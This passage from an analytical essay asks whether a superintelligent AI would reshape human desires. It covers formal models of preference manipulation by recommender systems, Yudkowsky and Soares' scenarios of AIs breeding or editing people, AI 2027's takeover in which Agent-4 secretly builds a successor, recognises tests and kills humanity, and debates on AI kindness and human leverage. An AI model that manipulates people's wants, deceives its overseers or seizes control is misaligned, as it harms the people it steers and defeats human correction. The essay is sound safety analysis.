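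In the example, paste is easier than dinner, but it isn't the easiest thing there is. If the system could make the woman just as pleased with nothing at all, it would save another 1 a day. Over fifty years that would justify spending up to 18,250 more on the change. The jars come from following this reasoning to its end. (It may even go past them, because a goal that scores pleasure without saying whose might be cheaper to meet with beings that aren't human, and then people would be replaced, which is a different outcome from reshaping.)

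Armstrong also noticed that the choice can depend on the arbitrary scale somebody picks for each possible goal. Suppose a programmer had recorded the paste-lover's pleasure as 2.5 instead of 10. A system that can't influence anybody would behave the same way, giving paste to a paste-lover and dinner to a dinner-lover. A system that can turn one into the other would compare 1.5 a day for a paste-lover with 2 for a dinner-lover, and would leave the woman alone however easy the change was. So two versions of a goal that lead to identical behaviour in a weak system can lead to opposite behaviour in a powerful one.

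He hoped to turn this into a warning sign. If small changes to the system's goal lead to large differences in what people end up wanting, something has gone wrong with how it learns from them. But he then realized that the system might turn people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, rather than fanatics for one particular goal. Many different goals would lead to the same yes-men, so the test would miss this case.

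The possibility of people who are pleased with whatever they get makes it more plausible that a superintelligence would reshape human wants, and harder to predict the details. Such people would be useful to almost any system that needs them to be pleased. But they would have no settled taste for porridge or coloured lights, and the system could give them something else next year if that took fewer resources.

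### A model in which desires can change

The standard mathematical description of a decision-making system is a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function R assigns a number to what happened. The system's task is to make the expected sum of those numbers as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues extended this to cases where the reward function represents a person's desires and those desires can change. Their model has five parts:

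- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, where each state θ includes anything that affects her judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the system
- T, a rule that gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state

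Loving dinner and loving paste are two values of θ. The important addition is the rule T, which lets the system's actions change θ as well as the world. The model has several reward functions but doesn't specify which one should score a given day, so somebody has to supply a rule for choosing. The choice wouldn't matter if one plan were best by every R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no such plan exists.

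Their main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to normal. Suppose the system scores every step by Bob's desires at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing yields 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time yields −100 at first and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30).

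Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a system that can permanently switch a person from her original desires to a different set. The system's best long-run average score without the switch is measured by her original desires, and its best average after the switch is measured by the new ones. If the average after the switch is higher by any fixed margin, then over a long enough period every optimal plan includes the switch. In the dinner example, the averages are 2 and 9, and their difference is the 7 in 7n. The theorem covers only simple worlds without chance events, and it assumes that the system scores each moment by the desires the person has at that moment.

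A machine could change someone's desires without surgery, by influencing what she does. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game where players put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and she starts out caring only about delivering soups. But each soup takes three onions and only one delivery, so someone who loved handling onions could do what she loves more often. The robot therefore has reason to block the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. In their model, one onion moves her taste halfway from deliveries to onions, and two move it three quarters of the way.

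### Eight answers to whose desires count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose desires count. The table shows what each rule would lead to if Bob started as his ordinary self and there were at least three steps.

| Whose desires score the outcome | What happens to Bob | Main cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment (real-time) | The system converts him | Rewards making later selves easy to please |
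| The person's at the end (final) | The system converts him, and would do so even with one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start (initial) | The system leaves him alone | Freezes old desires and can make the later self miserable |
| Those the person would have had at each moment without the system (natural shifts) | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on improving desires and can still cause bad changes |
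| The person's at each moment, but the system must keep desires on their natural course (constrained real-time) | The system leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead (myopic) | The system leaves him alone | Makes the system less capable and misses later harm |
| One version that somebody has picked out as correct (privileged) | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
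| Every version the person could become, each with a veto (ParetoUD) | The system leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Six of the eight rules can protect Bob, but most of them fail in other cases. The myopic rule fails with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not. The initial rule protects Bob only because he starts out sane. If he already believed in the conspiracies, the system would keep feeding them to him, and if he recovered, it would pull him back.

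One argument for the real-time rule is that only the present self lives through the present moment. If converted Bob really gets 100 from every theory, it isn't obvious why his pleasure should count for nothing. Carroll and colleagues reply that the rule adds up the ratings of different selves as though they used the same scale, an assumption philosophers dispute. Letting ordinary Bob object more strongly as the period gets longer wouldn't repair the example, because converted Bob could raise his own ratings in return and the escalation would never end.

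They reach a more troubling conclusion by comparing Bob with a woman called Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once energised she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudges and condemn the conspiracy theories, but no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

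One objection is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the system deceived anybody. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that anybody could extract every such fact from people and write it into the model. Their result does not prove that no right answer exists, but it gives reason to doubt that a designer could write one general formula that reliably distinguishes good influence from bad.

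### Scoring by present desires

The simplest remedy is to score everything by the desires people have now. The paste plan then yields −M, and the system has no reason to consider it. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses a thought experiment by Bostrom in which a machine's goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine may get better at guessing the contents, but it can't alter them by changing the person who wrote them, so it gains nothing by changing her.

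If an AI follows a fixed record of people's preferences, any mistake in that record persists. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI with the explicit values of the year 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. On a smaller scale, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. Updating the record from time to time may not help, because a person whom the system has kept from changing will report the same preferences again.

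This remedy doesn't reliably keep a system from changing people either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that judges outcomes by his initial desires pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. He ends up with different desires and is unhappy at every step, yet the outcome scores well because only his initial desires count.

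The woman with the dinners faces a similar risk. If she came to prefer quiet evenings as she got older, the system would still score those evenings by her former love of company. It might keep inviting her friends, and it would have some reason to stop her tastes from changing, since somebody who no longer likes company may not turn up. A machine would then be holding people to the desires they had in one particular year, which few would call leaving them as they are.

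### Comparing with the life she would have had

Desires also change without machines, so a more flexible remedy uses the desires people would have had if the system had done nothing as its standard. In 2022 Carroll, Russell and two others proposed estimating the preference shifts that a recommender system causes and penalising them, and they tested the method on simulated users.

A daily penalty for changing someone's desires works better than a one-off penalty. In the dinner example, a one-off penalty for changing the woman adds to M, so over fifty years the system would still change her if the total were below 127,750. A penalty of 7 or more for each day on which her desires differ from their natural course cancels the whole advantage of paste, however long the period. But this penalty also applies to changes that most people would welcome. A system that helped a smoker lose her craving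 would incur it, unless she would have lost the craving anyway.

Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, remove the reward for changing people without adding a penalty. An action can raise the woman's satisfaction by giving her better food or by changing what she likes. The system gets credit only for the effect of the food, scored by the tastes she would have had if the system hadn't changed them. Paste still scores 1 after her tastes change, so the system gains nothing by changing them on purpose.

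However, the system can still change her by accident. The approach assumes that accidental changes are milder than deliberate ones, which Farquhar and his co-authors call stability. Carroll and colleagues point out that a simulated recommender system in the Farquhar paper showed that this assumption can fail. The would-be poet is a problem here too. He would have kept his ambition without the system, so a system that scores outcomes by his natural desires still pushes him into poetry.

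Accidental changes matter less here because the claim is about steering what people want. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence more broadly, to include any departure from the natural course of a person's desires, even as a side effect. So some of the failures they report would be bad for the people affected but wouldn't support the claim.

All these methods require a definition of "without the system." With a phone app, one can at least imagine the phone without it. But a system with supreme control might run the farms, schools and hospitals for generations. The woman with the porridge would probably never have been born without it, so there is no natural course of her desires to compare with.

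### Keeping the system unsure

Russell's own remedy rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would ask its owner whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, and it would let her switch it off, because it isn't sure what she wants and so benefits from leaving her options open.

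This is a good defence against acting on a wrong guess, but a weaker one against reshaping what people want. Suppose the system doesn't know whether dinner with friends is worth 10 to the woman or only 4. It could ask her. It could also make her love paste, and then it would know exactly what she loves because it had created that preference. If satisfying her new preference counts as success, changing her removes both the uncertainty and the expense.

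According to the reader's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell replies to this worry that the machine should optimise human preferences themselves, not a stand-in for them. The reader wasn't convinced. The reply seems to work against a machine that fakes signs of satisfaction, such as the paralysed smiles, but a paste-lover's satisfaction is real. Carroll and colleagues also find that the difficulty remains when the system knows everything about a person's possible desires and how each arises. If so, uncertainty can't be the cause, and better learning won't solve the problem.

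An uncertain machine could also go wrong by leaving the person alone and changing its idea of what she wants. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they bend their desires to fit the facts, as when they decide that they never wanted the grapes they couldn't reach. He cites work by Everitt and Marcus Hutter on a machine that learns its goal from evidence and so has an incentive to arrange the evidence to point to an easier goal. They propose a fix but doubt that it works in general. A system with this fault might conclude that the woman had wanted paste all along. She would get paste and hate it, so the goal would have failed, but the system would not have reshaped her wants.

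### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming a superintelligence at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He and colleagues later proposed a similar instruction, which was to do what people would have told the machine to do if they knew everything it knows. This would avoid the problem with the year 1800, since better-informed slaveholders would presumably have come to oppose slavery. It would also rule out the paste plan if the woman would still want her friends after thinking it over.

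The obvious problem is that the better-informed woman is hypothetical, so nobody can ask her what she wants. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to find out what she would say. One is to correct the real woman's answers for every bias and error, which would take a complete theory of how people go wrong. The other is to put her in a state in which she makes no errors. Some philosophers who wrote about such an ideal judge concluded that the judge would have to be all-knowing. A superintelligence might estimate the answer far better than people could, but they couldn't check its estimate.

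Extrapolated volition also allows some reshaping. A smoker who thought clearly about her craving might well ask to lose it. Somebody else might decide on reflection that her expensive tastes use up too much that others need, and ask for a taste for paste. The system would then carry out almost the same operation as before, but it would do so because she would want it on reflection. The saving on dinners would matter only if it mattered to her. Whether that makes the operation acceptable is partly a moral question. Either way, even a system with a carefully chosen goal might leave people with very different desires from those they have today.

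### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues also propose their own rule, ParetoUD. The system may carry out a plan only if every version of the person, one for each set of desires they could come to have, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several plans pass, the system must choose one that couldn't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome, and unlike most of the other remedies, it doesn't require anyone to decide which version is the real one.

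The original woman would veto the paste plan, which yields −M by her standards. But the paste-lover also has a veto, even though she doesn't exist. If dinner with friends is worth only 1 to her, serving it yields 1 − 8 = −7 a day by her standards, so she vetoes dinner. The system then does nothing, and the real woman has to cook for herself. The same thing happens to Bob and Diana, because inaction is again the only plan that passes. The rule is safe, but it leads to inaction so often that a company that had spent billions on a superintelligence would be unlikely to adopt it.

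Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self's wants should count. A machine might learn to do the same. But parents who push too hard usually find out, because their children complain, ask an aunt for advice or move out. A system with supreme control would face no such correction unless its goals made it respond to objections, so its designers would have to get those goals right before it took over.

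## When the system cares about people only in part: editing and breeding them

A system that cares about people only in part may want something from them other than their pleasure, such as their approval. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued in detail that such a system would change people, though they expect humanity to go extinct.

### Why being useful wouldn't protect people

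Yudkowsky and Soares often hear people hope that an AI will keep humans around because they produce something it likes. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI similarly plans for an AI that cares about truth and curiosity to value people as a source of both. Yudkowsky and Soares test this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of their book's online companion, using the example of a preference for symmetry. They chose symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth and is therefore easier to think about calmly.

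An AI that loved symmetry could get more of it by replacing people than by keeping them. People have matching left and right halves and make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange a person's atoms into something far more symmetrical, and it could build factories that make symmetrical objects faster than a civilisation that makes them only incidentally.

Suppose the AI has a peculiar idea of symmetry by which humans score extremely well. The people alive today still wouldn't be the best possible humans by that standard, so the AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found or engineer even better ones. It wouldn't let them wander about, because storing them compactly would leave room for more. It might eventually stop keeping humans at all if it found another way to get the symmetry. Companies are already trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky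 and Soares expect far fewer cows if they succeed.

The system leaves people as they are only if no other arrangement of the same matter within its reach would give it more of what it wants. If the best arrangement is some altered kind of human, it reshapes people, and if the best is anything else, it replaces them. For a preference picked more or less at random, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the best arrangement were present humans, and hardly less of one if it were altered humans. So the reasoning for expecting the system to alter humans is usually also a reason to expect it to replace them, and anyone who uses it to argue for reshaping has to explain why the system would stop at altered humans.

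Symmetry is also a property of bodies, and a perfectly symmetrical person could want anything. Her desires matter to the system because it has to house her. If she hates her small room, she needs guards, and she may injure herself in a rage and become less symmetrical. Over enough generations, breeding people who like small rooms would probably take less effort than guarding people who hate them. The system therefore has an instrumental reason to change what people want.

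### Preserving humans, with alterations

People sometimes keep what they love even when they could trade it for something better. A museum that owned a Vermeer wouldn't swap it for a copy with more accurate perspective. An AI might likewise value the particular species that built it and want to preserve humans much as conservationists preserve wild animals. That preference would explain why it edited humans but didn't replace them.

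Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, that people don't preserve nature just as it is. They campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig die out almost unnoticed. Many would be glad to lose the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills half a million children a year. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. People who wanted to preserve the fly but disliked the agony it causes might, if they had the technology, change it so that the larvae inject an anaesthetic or the flies lay their eggs in plants.

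An AI's wish to preserve humans would presumably be mixed with its other preferences in the same way. It might find some human states of mind abhorrent, just as people find some animal habits abhorrent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it would make a new breed of humans with "music or loneliness edited out of them". They add that the real changes might be more complicated and impossible to predict.

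This is their closest example to the woman with the porridge, who never misses anyone beyond her four companions. It also shows how harmless an edit can sound. Few people enjoy loneliness, and many might accept an offer to remove it, but loneliness is part of what makes people phone their friends.

The comparison with the screwworm is weak because people want to change the fly to spare the animals it tortures, whereas the human love of music causes no comparable suffering. An AI that cared about other creatures the way humans do might therefore edit out cruelty and leave music alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there is no reason to expect an AI to care in that way, and that people also neglect the earwig, which harms nobody.

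### Caring in nearly the right way

More hopefully, an AI trained on human writing may pick up many human preferences, including a weak preference for free people to get what they want. If it ruled a galaxy, even a billionth of its attention might be plenty to give people that.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a system that has exactly the right concern for people, but very little of it, from one whose concern only resembles the right one. A small amount of the right concern might be enough, but a slightly wrong concern may lead to an awful outcome however strong it is, because a system with supreme control can achieve its goals exactly. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

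They then list ways an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still get it wrong. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite along with their love, or hold everybody to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous animals. The AI clearly steers human desires in only one of their seven examples, where it lets humanity grow and change but biases that growth toward its own odd preferences.

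Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples rather than predictions. They expect that events would never start down this path, and that if they did, the outcome would be stranger than anything on the list. So they support only the conditional claim that if a superintelligence kept humans for its own reasons, it would probably alter them.

### The chatbot that loves delighted users

Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a longer thought experiment about a company called Galvanic. Galvanic trains a chatbot, Mink, to delight its users so that they will pay higher monthly fees. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what Mink would do if it became extremely capable, developed wants of its own and gained the power to fulfil them.

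They start with a case they call a fairytale, in which training works perfectly and Mink wants conversations in which users express delight, as the company trained it to. Mink would still want the delight to come easily, so that it could fit in more conversations. It would prefer to keep people on drugs, or to breed them for "delightfulness" and house them in cheap cages, much as farmers treat chickens to get eggs and meat.

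This is reshaping, but it differs slightly from the paste plan, which had to make the woman really enjoy paste because the system scored her pleasure. Mink scores what people type, and breeding people who are easily delighted is only one way to get delighted messages. If miserable people could produce them just as well with less trouble, their misery would not lower Mink's score.

In the remaining cases, the link between what Mink was trained for and what it ends up wanting is more complicated. With a minor complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, which never get depressed, and replaces people with them. With a modest one, it comes to like text that is meaningless to humans, much as people came to like sweeteners with no calories. With a big one, it prefers angry partners. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review* (2025) that human wants have drifted so far from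 having children that no sensible forecaster would have predicted it.

Living humans appear only in the case with no complications, because in all the others Mink has found something that suits it better. Yudkowsky and Soares include the drugged and caged users, the most memorable part of the story, as a first step toward replacement, which they consider more realistic. They also say that none of the cases is a prediction.

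### Creatures that approve

*AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), combines extinction with something that looks a lot like reshaping. In its story, a company and its government race China to build increasingly capable AI systems. In the ending where nobody slows down, a system called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. The successor strikes a deal with a Chinese AI, and a system they design together takes over. By 2030 people are in the way of its factories, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans.

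In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth by 2035. Engineered human-like creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like surroundings all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. This satisfies "some of Agent-4's drives", but the passage doesn't say which.

The earlier description of Agent-4 suggests a possible reason for making these creatures. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks, making research progress and gaining knowledge and influence, and it has almost no concern for what people want. Its training rewarded work that looked good to whoever was judging it. Success would have repeatedly come with a supervisor's approval, so Agent-4 might have come to want approving supervisors for their own sake. It might then prefer the corgi-like creatures, which never disapprove, to real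 supervisors, much as a gull prefers an oversized false egg to its own.

Whether this counts as reshaping depends on where the creatures come from. If the system built them from human genomes, they might loosely count as human descendants, and the system has certainly chosen what they enjoy. But for the people living in 2030, the outcome is extinction, because the system killed them and made new beings with different desires instead of changing anyone's existing desires.

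### What breeders have done to animals' wants

All these stories draw on the example of farm animals and pets, so it matters how breeding has changed them. Many of the changes were physical, but people also changed what the animals want, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect.

A hen that has laid a clutch of eggs tends to feel an urge to sit on them, and while she sits, she stops laying. Egg producers therefore bred from hens that rarely felt this urge, and most hens in modern egg flocks never try to hatch anything. Breeders have removed a strong and complicated desire from nearly a whole population because it interfered with egg laying, the one thing they wanted from the hens. The edit that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine for loneliness would be similar.

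Producers bred meat chickens for weight, and modern birds grow several times as heavy as those of the 1950s did in the same number of weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some have such large breasts that they can't walk. Part of the extra weight comes from extra appetite. The birds that farms keep for breeding live longer than the ones people eat, and they would damage their health if they ate as much as they wanted, so farms ration their food and they are often hungry. Breeders increased a desire that farms then had to leave unsatisfied, and a system that kept people for something other than their contentment could easily do the same.

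In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms, breeding only those that were calmest around people in each generation. He and his colleagues kept the foxes' contact with humans brief, so that they would select for inherited tameness rather than the effects of handling. Within a few decades, many of the foxes wagged their tails at visitors and whined for attention. They had come to want human company, and their cubs inherited that desire. Some also had floppy ears or patchy coats, which nobody had selected for, though biologists dispute how many of these traits the fur-farm foxes already had.

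Wolves took thousands of years to become dogs, and the change may have begun without a plan, when bolder wolves fed on scraps near human camps. Hand-raised wolves can become attached to their keepers, but they are much less likely than dogs to look to a person for help when they can't complete a task. Later breeders selected for more specific desires, such as the border collie's lasting and fairly complicated desire to herd. A collie stalks and chases sheep much as a wolf would, but it normally stops short of killing them, and without sheep it may try to herd children or bicycles.

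Dogs also show that affection doesn't prevent harmful changes. Pug owners generally adore their pugs, but breeders selected for flat faces because people liked the look, and the faces are now so flat that many pugs have trouble breathing.

### What the animals can't tell us

Breeding shows that someone with power over another species, and a specific interest in it, may alter the animals' desires whenever those desires get in the way. Improved conditions on some farms also reflect what the people in power care about. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the pressure for better treatment to people who care about chickens directly, since wanting cheap eggs would never produce it.

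But breeding is poor evidence that a superintelligence would have such an interest. Farmers kept hens because they had no other way to get eggs. A superintelligence would probably have other ways to get whatever it wanted from people, unless it wanted something that only counted if it came from people. When tractors and cars became good enough, people kept far fewer horses instead of breeding better carthorses.

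The examples are also unrepresentative. Humans have had overwhelming power over a huge number of species but have bred only a small fraction of them to suit themselves, with dogs the best-known case. They have ignored most of the others, taken their habitat or killed them off, usually without thinking about what those animals wanted. If we knew only that one species had power over another, we should therefore consider neglect or destruction more likely than domestication.

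Competition is another difference, and it makes the comparison look slightly less bleak for humans. A farmer who raises slow-growing chickens may lose customers to one who doesn't, so part of what happened to chickens was due to market pressure rather than anyone's wishes. A system in full control would have no such rivals, so it could keep people in comfort if it wanted to.

The online essay *Are we the Wolves now?* applies the comparison to humans and suggests that an AI might breed people for obedience, calm or specialised minds. It offers no data, but it ends with a good question about whether a few wolf packs would be left in the wild. Some real wolves did stay wild, as making dogs didn't require domesticating all of them, and an AI might not need to change every human either.

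### Would slight kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky draw the wrong lesson from how people treat animals. In an online exchange with Soares, he argued that people care a little about whether actual cows get what those cows want, as well as having preferences about cows that a redesigned cow could satisfy better. People kill cows because they gain from it, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

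Christiano calls this kindness, by which he means only giving some weight, perhaps very little, to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. He is confident that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to it. A superintelligence could be far less kind and still do a great deal, because it would have far more resources. The title of a related discussion expresses this hope: *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*.

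He gives several reasons why an AI might be kind to this degree. Humans are the only minds so far with human-level abilities, and they are at least slightly kind. Their preferences are a jumble, and the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. A tiny amount of kindness uses almost none of a system's resources, so training would hardly select against it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward the systems for treating people well.

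It would be silly to expect AIs to enjoy art just because humans do, and one could object that expecting them to be kind makes the same mistake. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to be kind to it, so people didn't pick the question because they happen to be kind. He does find one counter-argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while human ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, which could eventually train the kindness out. But he thinks this would happen only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

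He still gives about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In the discussion of kindness at one part in a trillion, the main reasons for an estimate of this size are risks other than indifference. For example, AIs that care a bit might fail to coordinate on sparing people, or a war during the takeover might kill many. According to the same discussion, people might also survive by bargaining, even with systems that didn't care about them.

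Soares replied that kindness could mean too many different things. He wrote that he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the money could instead help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He also guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes. In his view, even human kindness includes a desire to improve whoever receives it.

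Partial care for people can be enough to keep a system from destroying them but not enough to keep it from reshaping them. Suppose a system gives a weight of 1 to people living as they choose and 2 to its own taste for cheerful humans. It already controls many star systems, so taking the Earth for its factories is worth only 0.001. The system would leave people the Earth, but it would make them more cheerful even if that meant overriding how they choose to live.

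| What the system does | People live as they choose | Its taste is met | Gain or cost in matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the Earth for factories | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Leaves people alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes everyone cheerful | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves people alone and makes cheerful humans on another planet | 1 | 2 | −0.001 | 2.999 |

The system's kindness easily outweighs its interest in the Earth and in the atoms people are made of, so people survive. But kindness protects people's desires only if it also outweighs everything else the system would like people to be, and those other preferences may be just as strong. If the system had to choose between leaving people alone and making them cheerful, it would change them.

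The option in the last row scores best. With so many resources to spare, the system can leave existing people alone and satisfy its taste elsewhere, as people bred dogs without eliminating wolves. This works if the system likes cheerful humans, but not if it dislikes sad ones. If the weight of 2 applies only when no sad humans exist anywhere, the second planet adds nothing, the last row's score falls to 0.999, and the system edits everyone. Soares anticipated a similar suggestion, that people might copy the alien civilisation, grant one copy's wishes and teach the other friendship. He wrote that he was sceptical for various reasons, but did not explain them.

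Christiano's main reply was that ordinary people who try to help someone and find that she hates the help will try something else. They ask her what she wants and leave her some room to run her own life, and they don't need a theory of what she would want if she were perfectly informed. He thinks few people besides some utilitarians would keep giving help that its recipients considered no better than murder.

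Soares then described a different worry, that the creatures might never hate the help. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The woman with the porridge could be the result of such a process. Her great-grandparents may have accepted a machine that did the cooking, and her grandparents may have accepted simpler meals that suited the machine. Nobody need have complained along the way, so a system that only checked for objections would have found nothing wrong.

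Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, doubted that kindness toward existing creatures would survive much reflection, even in humans. He expected an AI with some concern for human-like things to direct that concern at an exaggerated ideal that suits it better than actual people do. For a language model, this ideal might be a mind better than any human at producing internet text, though he called that very speculative. Christiano took this as a prediction about what people would value after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up nearly all their kindness toward existing creatures.

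By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved slightly toward the claim. He wrote that he was taking more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred, and that the argument plausibly supported a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. He gave this low figure only as a minimum and hadn't settled on an estimate. Partial care would make reshaping likely only if Christiano is roughly right about how easily an AI comes to care about people and Soares is roughly right about how flawed that care would be. Both could be right, but neither argued for that combination.

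### What would tell the two views apart

Researchers could put an AI system in charge of weaker creatures in a simulation and give it an easy way to alter what they want. The creatures should be able to talk, and their wants should be unlike human ones, so that a system that had merely copied human tastes wouldn't look respectful by accident. If Christiano is right, at least some systems will ask the creatures what they want and go along with it, even when the systems would prefer something else. If Soares is right, systems that seem to care will tend to steer the creatures' wants, especially when they can do it through small changes that the creatures accept one at a time.

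Comparing results across weaker and stronger models would be more informative than any single test. Christiano's view would fit a pattern in which models' respect for people stays steady or becomes more reliable as models improve. Habryka's view predicts that this respect will become less reliable, particularly when a model has a long time to reflect on what kindness means.

A system might behave well only because it had recognised the test, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that humane behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has many more options. To rule this out, researchers would need to look inside the system to see whether its decisions were based on the creatures' own wishes or on its idea of what they ought to be.

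Part of the dispute is about humans, and is easier to study. Christiano's case starts from the premise that people give some weight to what weaker creatures want. One could ask people which wild animals they would alter if it were free and safe. If they would change the screwworm fly but leave harmless animals alone, however ugly, that would favour Christiano, because it would mean people override what an animal wants mainly to protect its victims. If they would also make the giant earwig prettier, that would favour Soares, and the way people have bred pugs is already some evidence for his side.

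## What supreme control adds, and whether one system could have it

An AI that would like people to be more cheerful is no great threat while they can switch it off. Supreme control makes it a threat, because nobody could then resist, punish or reverse what it did. But the AI would also need people less, so it would have fewer reasons to reshape them.

### Control, advantage and influence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is big enough for complete world domination. Whoever has such a lead may decline to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It is debatable whether that lead was decisive, but the American government never tried to rule the world with it.

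If somebody does use the advantage to take over, the result is a singleton. It need not be an AI, since Bostrom counts a world government as a possible singleton. If that government held elections, voters could remove it, so it wouldn't have supreme control even though it had no rivals.

Influencing people requires much less than full control. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence called Agent-5 advises senior American officials by the end of 2027. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day, and losing it would feel like losing a best friend. Agent-5 could attempt a coup but holds back, because people could probably still unplug it.

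### What people would lose

A system that depends on the staff of a power station lacks supreme control, even if it has the best weapons in the world, because the staff can stop working.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, identifies two sources of human leverage over an AI: it may need something that people supply, and they may be able to damage it if cooperation breaks down. The paper's model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. Let θ be the fraction of its output that it could produce without their help, and γ the fraction that they could destroy if negotiations failed. The largest share of resources that the AI would leave to people is then

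1 − θ + γ

People may not need a large share of resources, because AI makes resources more productive. If it makes them ten times as productive, a tenth of them is enough to keep people as well off as they were before AI. An AI that can produce 60 percent of its output alone would leave people up to 40 percent of resources in return for their help, which is more than they need. An AI that can produce 95 percent alone would leave them at most 5 percent, and to get their tenth they would have to be able to destroy more than another 5 percent of its output. Under supreme control, the AI can produce everything alone (θ = 1) and people can destroy nothing (γ = 0), so it has no reason to leave them anything.

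These are upper limits. Mohseni also shows that an AI with enough bargaining power would pay people only what it takes to keep them working, which may be less than they had before AI existed.

Without leverage, people also lose the power to correct the system, which would take complaints seriously only if its goals gave it a reason to. Consent also depends partly on leverage. A surgeon asks for a signature partly because a court would punish her for operating without one. A system that nobody can punish might still ask for consent, but people would not necessarily be free under its control, even if it were kind.

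Laws and promises don't obviously solve this. If people can no longer enforce a law, another AI or a constraint inside the system must enforce it, and Mohseni points out that people would then depend on what that AI cares about or on whether the constraint holds. A party that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, and people who foresee this may stop the development of an AI that could have benefited everyone. The best time to get a binding commitment is therefore while people can still stop development.

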